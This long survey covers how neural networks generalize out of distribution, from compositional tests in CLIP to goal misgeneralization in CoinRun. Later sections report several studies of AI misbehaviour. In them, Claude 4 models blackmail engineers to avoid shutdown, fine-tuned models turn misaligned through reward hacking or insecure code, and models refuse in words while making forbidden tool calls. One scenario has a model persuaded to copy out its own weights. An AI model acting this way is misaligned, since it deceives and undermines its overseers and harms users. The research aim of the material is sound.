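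*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) finds that robots can generalize to unseen sequences of subtasks if training covers every pair of subtasks. For example, a task with three steps and three options for each step has 27 possible sequences, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair of options from different steps. When demonstrations were limited, concentrating them on such a set worked better than spreading them over all sequences. Small training sets that only ensured that each subtask appeared somewhere gave poor results.

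### How often each element appears

Real image collections cover combinations unevenly and leave most possible ones out. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how CLIP handles combinations missing from its training images. They counted how often each of 945 kinds of object appeared in those images. They then searched two standard collections of captioned photos and selected the cases in which every object had appeared in training, but never all of them together. The model had to find the photo that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photo, and an answer counted as correct if the match was among its top ten choices.

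When the model searched for photos, it did about as well on new combinations as on those from training, but it did slightly worse on the new ones when it searched for captions. These results held for several network designs and for training sets of 3 million to 400 million images.

The frequency of each object on its own predicted how well the model did. Wiedemer and colleagues summarize the frequencies of the objects in a case by their geometric mean:

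$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} f(o_i)\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $f(o_i)$ is the number of training images that contain object $o_i$, and $m$ is the number of objects in the test case. For example, if one object appears in a million images and another in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that each appear in 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises the mean equally, but this takes nine million more images for the common object and only 900 for the rare one. The mean therefore rises fastest when images of the rarest object are added, and the researchers recommend balancing how often different objects occur.

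The test has two weaknesses. In a photo with more than two objects, the full set may be new even though every pair in it is familiar. A system may also find the right photo without much understanding of how its objects relate, by looking for each object separately and picking the photos that contain them all.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing matters too. They measured how strongly two words go together in the captions of CLIP's training data:

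$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they appear together less often. Because it divides by the frequency of each word, it separates the effect of a rare pairing from the effect of a rare object. Qu and Xie used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs and had CLIP name one of the objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated ones. The gap narrowed only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest.

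An image generator may draw unlikely pairs less well, which could account for some of the gap. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real photos, and found a gap there too, of 10 points. Training the model further on pasted images shrank the gap on other pasted images to 1 point, but made little difference on generated images.

The two studies are compatible because they use different tests. A model that gets ten tries to find a photo may still succeed when it recognizes one object somewhat less well. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can recognize familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably when the combination is unusual.

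### When the answer is not the sum of its parts

The proof on the grid relies on each part contributing separately to the features. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied what happens when the parts don't contribute separately to the correct answer. Their theory covers kernel models, which keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them. Very wide networks behave approximately like kernel models under some conditions.

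A kernel model compares a new input $x$ with each training input $x_i$ and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ measures similarity and training sets the numbers $a_i$. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. With two parts, such as shape and colour, $K$ takes just three values, which we can call $K_0$, $K_1$ and $K_2$ for zero, one and two shared parts. No training input shares both parts with an unseen pair, so $K_2$ never comes up, and the formula becomes

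$$f(x) = K_0 \sum_i a_i + (K_1 - K_0)\Big(\sum_{i:\ \text{same shape}} a_i + \sum_{i:\ \text{same colour}} a_i\Big)$$

For an unseen pair of shape and colour, the model can only add a constant, a number for the shape and a number for the colour. For a pair in training, it also has a term that depends on the exact pair, so it can learn any answer.

When an input has more than two parts, the model can also use smaller combinations of parts that it has seen. Suppose a signal determines which of two features decides an object's category. Adding one value for the signal and one for each feature can't express this rule. The model can still handle a new pair of features if each has appeared with the signal before, because it adds a value for the signal combined with the first feature to a value for the signal combined with the second.

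For some tasks, no such sum gives the right answers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are on one team, Dan, Eve and Fay are on another, and a model must judge whether two people are teammates. Training includes every pair that involves Bob or Eve, and the answers for the other pairs follow from these. Ann and Cat are both teammates of Bob, so they are teammates of each other. Fay is a teammate of Eve and Ann is not, so Ann and Fay are on different teams.

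Let a positive score mean "teammates" and a negative one "not teammates". The score for an unseen pair is the sum of a value for the first person, $g$, and a value for the second, $h$. Therefore

$$\text{score}(\text{Ann}, \text{Cat}) + \text{score}(\text{Dan}, \text{Fay}) = \text{score}(\text{Ann}, \text{Fay}) + \text{score}(\text{Dan}, \text{Cat})$$

because both sides equal $g(\text{Ann}) + g(\text{Dan}) + h(\text{Cat}) + h(\text{Fay})$. The correct answers require the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. At least one of the four answers must be wrong, however many examples of the other pairs the model has seen.

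Even when a sum gives the right answer, a kernel model may not find it, because it partly memorizes the training pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate this with the task of adding two numbers between −4 and 4. If $p$ of the numbers appear in training together with every other number, the model's answers for unseen pairs are the correct ones multiplied by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the features represent single numbers rather than exact pairs, and is at most 0.5. If $S = 0.4$ and training includes only pairs that contain a zero, then $p = 1$ and $m$ is 2/3, so the model answers 4.7 for 3 + 4. If training includes every pair that contains −1, 0 or 1, then $m$ is 0.86 and the answer is 6.

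Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks trained to add the values of handwritten digits or other images, and larger training sets reduced it. In the task with the signal, deep networks did better than chance when training left out only some combinations of features. In the hardest version, the signal alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training cases, and the networks relied on that shortcut and did worse than chance on the new combinations. The theory therefore describes these networks fairly well, though Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test it on very large models and say that other ways of learning could escape the limits it describes.

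One way to escape them is to build the structure of the task into the network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The correct output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Training covers every case except 100 and 110.

| First two inputs | Output if the third is 0 | Output if the third is 1 |
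|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | not in training | 0 |
| 11 | not in training | 1 |

Suppose the network must first reduce the first two inputs to an intermediate value with only two possible settings, then combine that value with the third input. The inputs 00 and 01 need different settings because their outputs differ. When the third input is 1, 10 gives the same output as 01, so it must share that setting, and 11 must share the setting of 00. The network then gives the correct missing outputs, 1 for 100 and 0 for 110. With a third setting available, the network could give 10 its own setting, and training wouldn't determine the output for 100. Li proves that this kind of generalization is guaranteed only if the network's steps match those of the task and each intermediate value contains only the necessary information.

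Training data can also include the intermediate steps. In an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, models that worked step by step solved nearly all the unseen sequences of substitution tables that models answering directly failed to solve.

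## What is out of distribution for a model trained on web text and then fine-tuned?

In the experiments on new combinations, the researchers could list exactly what the training data contained because they had built it themselves. Nobody can write such a list for a large language model, which learns from trillions of words of web text before its developers train it further on conversations and tasks.

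Checking whether a text occurred in the training data does not help decide whether it is out of distribution, because nearly every newly written paragraph is absent from that data, including many that models handle well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible strings of 20 tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion of them. Most of the possible strings are gibberish, but even if only five tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 95 trillion sensible strings of 20 tokens and about $10^{70}$ of 100 tokens. Looking for exact matches is therefore as uninformative for text as checking whether a new image lies in the convex hull of the training images.

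Hardly any text lies outside the support of the training distribution, because people post misspellings, random characters and almost every kind of document on the web. The support is therefore little use for deciding what is out of distribution. We can instead ask how common a kind of text is, but the answer depends on how we divide texts into kinds.

### Typos and internal activity

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, got around this by training a small model on text that should contain no typos. The model had 25 million parameters and learned from 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. It read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. The researchers then misspelled a chosen share of the words. For this model, misspelled words are outside the support of the training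 distribution, or nearly so.

To measure the effect inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the model's internal activity from a few items on a long list of features, in this case 4,096. As the share of misspelled words rose, the number of active features rose almost in a straight line. Stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than clean ones. The paper combines this with the rebuilding error in a single score:

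$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at one token, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $Dz$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $x$. The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the autoencoder's own training data. In the second term, $p_i$ is the share of that data on which feature $i$ is active. A feature's weight is zero if it is active half the time and about 4.6 if it is active 1% of the time, so the score is high when rare features are strongly active.

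Suresh and colleagues then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82% to 75% for GPT-4o mini and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The web is full of typos, so misspelled questions are not new to these models in the way they are to the small model. The results show that typos can lower accuracy even when the training data contained them, but not that these models fail on kinds of input absent from training.

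The score also depends on the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on a collection of chats, so a high score means that a text is unusual compared with those chats, whether or not such text was common in Llama's pretraining data.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, explicitly choose their reference data, which are examples of requests that belong to the job a company has given its model. They need only these examples to detect requests outside that job. They record the ten strongest features at each layer and count how often each feature in one layer occurs with each feature in the next. A new request gets a high anomaly score if its sequence of features is improbable given the examples. In a simpler version, pairs of features in neighbouring layers separated the two kinds of request better than the features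 alone, with an average AUC of 0.92 against 0.84.

The method did well when the topics were broad. With the smaller of two models, it did badly on a dataset of 150 narrowly defined requests. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features too coarse to tell such requests apart. Such coarseness is a serious limitation if the concern is what a model does rather than what a text is about, because a request to check a company's accounts and a request to falsify them may differ very little in topic and style.

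### Overlap with the training data

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to establish that a test set is out of distribution for large models that other people had trained. Their benchmark is for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, so it doesn't cover text alone. It has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a photo contains a common kind of object. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, helped select the items. A photo and an object count as out of distribution if the photo matches the object's name poorly or matches another object's name better. This selects objects that are incidental to the scene or look unusual.

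To support the label, Lin and colleagues built a companion set by the same rules and estimated how many of its items had a match in the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the models, the overlap was below their 5% tolerance even at the upper end of the margin of error. The training data of closed models are secret, so for those they relied on accuracy. Most models scored 20% to 30% lower on the hardest items than on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o scored 26% lower.

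The accuracy drop is weak evidence of novelty, because the selection favours items that other models find difficult. A half-hidden pedestrian is hard to spot even for a model trained on many street photos. The overlap estimate is better evidence, but it should be compared with the same estimate for ordinary items, because almost any new photo may lack a close match in the training data, as almost any new paragraph does. Three models also gained about 10% on the hardest items when prompted to reason step by step, which suggests that they already had the knowledge they needed from training.

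### How far out, and in which respect

Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that dividing inputs into in and out of distribution is too coarse, and that how well a network generalizes depends on how far out of distribution an input is and in what ways. Herd uses the example of a network that learns to recognize forks.

Herd compares the training data to an island. Photos of the training forks from held-out angles are on land, and a new fork of similar design is near the shore. If the training forks had three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training data on most sides but none nearby in one important dimension. A fork with six tines is in a bay, because only the number of tines is unfamiliar. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is out at sea. In the terms used for the shape-drawing models, four tines is a gap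 and six is out of range.

Herd places most tests of language models close to the training distribution. Training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will behave well when running the world requires it to generalize far from that distribution.

A commenter on the post objected that this picture works for functions of ordinary numbers, but nobody seems to know how to apply it to strings of tokens, which have no natural order. One could measure how badly the model predicts a text, but that would be circular, because it would define unfamiliar text as text the model predicts badly. The commenter also doubted that developers could broaden the training data much, because in so many dimensions, covering even a slightly larger region would spread the examples far more thinly.

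Herd admitted not knowing how to describe the space. The dimensions that matter are probably abstract, such as honesty or following instructions, and a model's training determines which it represents. A model might learn to be honest in general or only when someone can check, and examples that fit both don't determine which it learns.

The charge of circularity matters less if the aim is only to predict mistakes. Experiments can test whether a model makes more errors on text it predicts badly, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities were a better guide to its errors than word counts from its training data. But the charge is hard to answer when the concern is the model's conduct, because the text describing a situation in which nobody can check whether the model is honest may be ordinary.

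### Familiar from reading, but never corrected

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage has its own training distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example responses that its developers chose. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Developers correct the model's behavior only in the later stages, which cover a much narrower range of situations than the web.

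A situation can therefore be in distribution for pretraining but out of distribution for all later training. Many science-fiction stories feature an AI that resists being switched off. A model pretrained on them can continue such a story fluently, but its developers may never have placed it in a scenario where it is about to be switched off and rewarded it for accepting that decision.

The setting can also change while the subject stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats a language model's evaluation distribution as a combination of the prompts, their format and the scoring rule. A model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the form of interaction change. A claim that an input is out of distribution for a fine-tuned model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies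 both the stage of training and how the input differs.

### Safety training in chat and conduct with tools

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks by collecting the reward without doing the work as intended, and then misbehaved in other ways too. Safety training on chat prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code.

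In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of split after planting the bad behaviour on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with undisclosed security flaws, which earlier work had shown makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chats. Afterwards, the models gave harmless answers to the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but still gave harmful answers when the prompt shared features with the code training data.

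In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data. The table gives the share of harmful answers to the same questions, asked plainly or with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Asked plainly, up to 90% insecure code in the mix | Asked for a Python string, 20% insecure code | Asked for a Python string, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
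| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A string format has nothing to do with whether an answer is harmful, so the models' behavior had come to depend on a cue that happened to mark the insecure examples. The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o models trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of their answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. These cases are artificial, because developers do not knowingly include so many bad examples. However, the format cue still produced some harmful answers when insecure code was only 5% of the mix.

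### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar gap in their training, although the training contained no planted examples. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was missing coverage, rather than some part of training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools. In situations it did not cover, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

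Some of their evidence fits this well. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped a particular character. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

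They also fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
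| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The chats in the last row involve no tools, and the person with the dilemma is the user, so the tests were out of distribution in both respects. Yet training on these chats worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The original safety training must therefore have lacked more than examples with tools. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

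In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' requests from the chat training but added descriptions of tools the model did not need and more varied system prompts (the background instructions that come before a conversation). Test scores then improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Since the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment does not show which helped.

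The explanation remains a hypothesis, because a remedy can work even if the lack of it didn't cause the problem. The experiments also come from one company and use a small set of fictional scenarios. But they are good evidence that training on ordinary chats did not determine how the model would act in these situations.

### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the gap more directly in five models with downloadable weights. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for chat and one for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to classify a tool call as unsafe, for instance if it requested protected data or gave a false authorization.

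| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe call with tools | The same share when the system prompt stressed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's figure is low more because it rarely used tools than because it used them safely. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The requests given to models with tools also named particular tools, while the chat versions did not, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

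Gupta and colleagues built on *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested six leading models for runs in which the model refused in words but made a forbidden tool call anyway. It found 219 such runs even when the system prompt stressed safety. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals in words came with a forbidden call, the highest rate in the study. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the model's words only after its last tool call, so in some runs the model may have looked at the records and then declined to go on. That still involves a forbidden call, but it is a smaller failure than carrying out a request while claiming to refuse it.

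Refusals sometimes carry over from plain text to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied seven smaller models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. They trained models to refuse such requests in plain text, without tools. In three cases this reduced the harmful calls but did not eliminate them, and the models kept using the tool for harmless requests. Each case rests on a single training run. Counting calls alone can also mislead, since Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67% of them, mostly from memory.

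The size of the gap therefore varies from model to model. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Nawal and colleagues had access to all of their models' training data, so they can show that models behave differently in chat than when using tools, but they cannot trace the difference to a particular omission from that data. Dubiński and colleagues could do so because they had mixed the training data themselves.

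### Training on the decisions that matter

Herd proposes to narrow such gaps by training on the decisions that would matter most, in widely varied settings. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should help copy its own parameters out of its developer's control, because leaving them there risks a disaster. In another, the model infers that it could influence people so that the world runs in ways they would like better. The aim is to train on such choices directly, rather than hope that good behaviour in small tasks extends to them.

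Anthropic's experience gives this mixed support. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations unlike its training, however, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had not trained on those dilemmas, and its safety training used more varied material, including documents about Anthropic's principles. Commenters on Herd's post add that Sonnet 4.5's training seems to have made it better at recognizing tests, so part of its improvement may be limited to situations that look like tests.

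## Which kind of novelty shows what goal a system has learned?

If training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at recognizing tests, its low blackmail rate has two possible explanations. The model may have learned not to harm people, or it may have learned not to harm people when a situation looks like a test. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict good behaviour. Distinguishing them requires a situation where the two goals lead to different actions. Such a situation may differ from the training data in only one detail, and many situations far from the training data would not help. The clearest evidence comes from simple video games, where researchers control what changes between training and testing.

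### The coin in CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Agents earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies and obstacles.

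The intended goal was to reach the coin, but the agent behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level. On every training level, pursuing either goal leads to the same actions and the same reward. So the reward was correct throughout training but did not determine which goal the agent learned. This is goal misgeneralization, where a system acts competently in a new situation but towards a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

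An agent that runs to the right touches many coins by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company Aligned AI, reports that a trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it on 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. The agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

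### New levels and a moved coin

A program generates CoinRun's levels, so an agent can play levels it has never seen. It plays them well as long as the coin is at the end. Nearly every image from a new level lies outside the convex hull of the agent's training images. Its success on these levels doesn't show whether it learned to reach the coin or the end of the level, because either goal would lead it to go right.

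Moving the coin is, by most measures of distance, a smaller change than rearranging a level's platforms and enemies, because it alters two small patches of the image rather than a large part of it. Yet the agent handles the rearranged level and runs past the moved coin.

The moved coin is an unseen combination of familiar elements. The agent has seen coins and the middle of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. The coin appeared in only one of its possible positions during training, so coverage was as low as possible. As on the grid where every digit had its own colour, the training data fit two rules equally well.

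Not every unseen combination would expose the proxy, though. For example, a familiar enemy could appear on a kind of platform where it has never stood before, but both kinds of agent would jump over it. Moving the coin exposes the proxy because it creates a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goals require different actions.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a maze where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

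In another version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position gave no clue. The researchers then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but not if they wanted it to find yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with either goal.

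An agent may choose a yellow gem over a red line without having learned to seek yellow. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. In the original game, the agent received a shrunken image in which lines were invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, their first agent still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red.

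The explanation is that computers store colour as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking at the red values alone or the green values alone. Agents whose training differed only in the random numbers that set their initial parameters and training levels ended up relying on different colours. In mazes with a black background, they split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. The choice of colour explained only about half of the variation in whether agents chose the gem or the red line.

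A situation that distinguishes between goals can thus rule one out without identifying the agent's actual goal. Testing one agent also doesn't show for certain what another will do. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

These biases also vary with the set-up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach objects such as a red cross, and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did.

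An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't match the intended goal perfectly. In a fourth game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal or that come up more often, as keys do because the agent needs one before it can open a chest.

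### Failures of capability and failures of goal

A system that does badly in a new situation may have lost its skill or may be using its skill for something else. Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and during training a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing sensible. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Its input included its past rewards, so it could have detected the mistake.

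| Test | What was new | What the agent did | What this reveals about its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, new level, coin at the end | the layout | reached the coin | nothing, since both goals lead there |
| CoinRun, coin moved | the coin's position | ran past it to the end | it pursues the end of the level |
| Spheres, view upside down | the whole image | got stuck | nothing, since it pursued no goal competently |
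| Spheres, partner that goes the wrong way | the partner's route | followed the partner | it pursues following the partner |

Turning the view upside down changes far more of the input than changing the partner's route, but only the change of route gives evidence about the agent's goal. The change of route also lowers the reward more. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that followed its misleading partner ended far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

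Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there. They say its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs in a test when the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not require the model to be capable of the intended goal, so it also covers an agent that pursues something else because it could not have done what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, since "a little tuning" is vague.

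A system's own success can also create a situation that shows which goal it learned. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns points for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Unintended goals can also appear without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked for the value of 6.

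Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are poor evidence of how often it happens.

### Why more data may not help

Suppose that before training we think a network is 1,000 times as likely to learn the proxy as the intended goal, perhaps because the proxy is simpler. Bayes' rule gives the odds after training if we treat each training situation as evidence about which goal the network has:

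$$\frac{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{intended})} \times \prod_{i} \frac{P(\text{rewarded action } i \mid \text{proxy})}{P(\text{rewarded action } i \mid \text{intended})}$$

When both goals call for the same action, the last fraction is 1. A billion such situations multiply the odds by $1^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 1$, so the odds remain 1,000 to 1 in favor of the proxy.

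Now add situations in which the rewarded action, such as turning back for the coin, is 100 times as probable under the intended goal as under the proxy. One of them reduces the odds to 10 to 1 for the proxy. Two make them 10 to 1 for the intended goal. Three give

$$1000 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1000}$$

which is 1,000 to 1 for the intended goal. Three well-chosen situations achieve what a billion ordinary ones cannot.

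The billion situations leave the odds unchanged only if the goals agree in them almost exactly. If each one favoured the intended goal by one part in a hundred million, together they would multiply its odds by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, which is enough to overturn the initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

Armstrong and colleagues let a CoinRun agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but gave it no reward there. Their company's proprietary algorithm then produced two reward functions that both fitted the original training, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. A person chose the right one after seeing one image for each. After further training on the chosen function, without any actual reward, the agent got the coin on 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent.

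### What the calculation leaves out

Reinforcement learning does not apply Bayes' rule. It makes behaviour more likely when that behaviour earns more than the system's current average. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a system that chooses among several fixed ways of behaving, called policies. Policy $i$ has probability $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$, and $\bar{R}$ is the system's overall average. Each probability depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, which training changes at the rate

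$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Suppose the proxy policy has probability 0.6, the intended policy 0.3 and a useless policy 0.1, and they earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the proxy's score rises at a rate of $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and the intended policy's at 0.03. The proxy pulls further ahead although both earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model, as long as some policy earns less than the best. Situations that leave the odds unchanged under Bayes' rule can therefore strengthen an initial leaning in reinforcement learning.

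They also tested the idea on a small language model. They first taught it to answer half the time as "Alice", who answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and half the time as "Bob", who did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers deliberately trained both policies into the model, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, not that ordinary training produces it.

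Networks also give up a proxy less readily than the calculation suggests. Langosco and colleagues trained some of their mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the upper right corner, so heading for the corner no longer always worked. The mice still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

The calculation covers only two goals, whereas the maze agents had at least three candidates: yellow, the red values and the green values. It also assumes that the network has a single goal everywhere. A network might instead turn back for the coin on three distinguishing levels and run to the end on all others. Three nearly identical situations therefore provide little more evidence than one.

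Finally, the calculation does not account for the order of training. Brown and Young trained agents to pursue one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the new goal. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

The number of distinguishing situations that training needs therefore has to be found by experiment. It depends partly on how training selects its levels, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found when it compared randomly drawn levels with levels chosen because the agent scored far below the best possible score.

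### Reward models and the $100 offer

In language models, too, a large change in the input is different from one that shows which goal the model has learned. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that has learned from examples to judge which of two responses is better. If the reward model has learned a proxy for quality, the language model trained on its scores can learn the same proxy.

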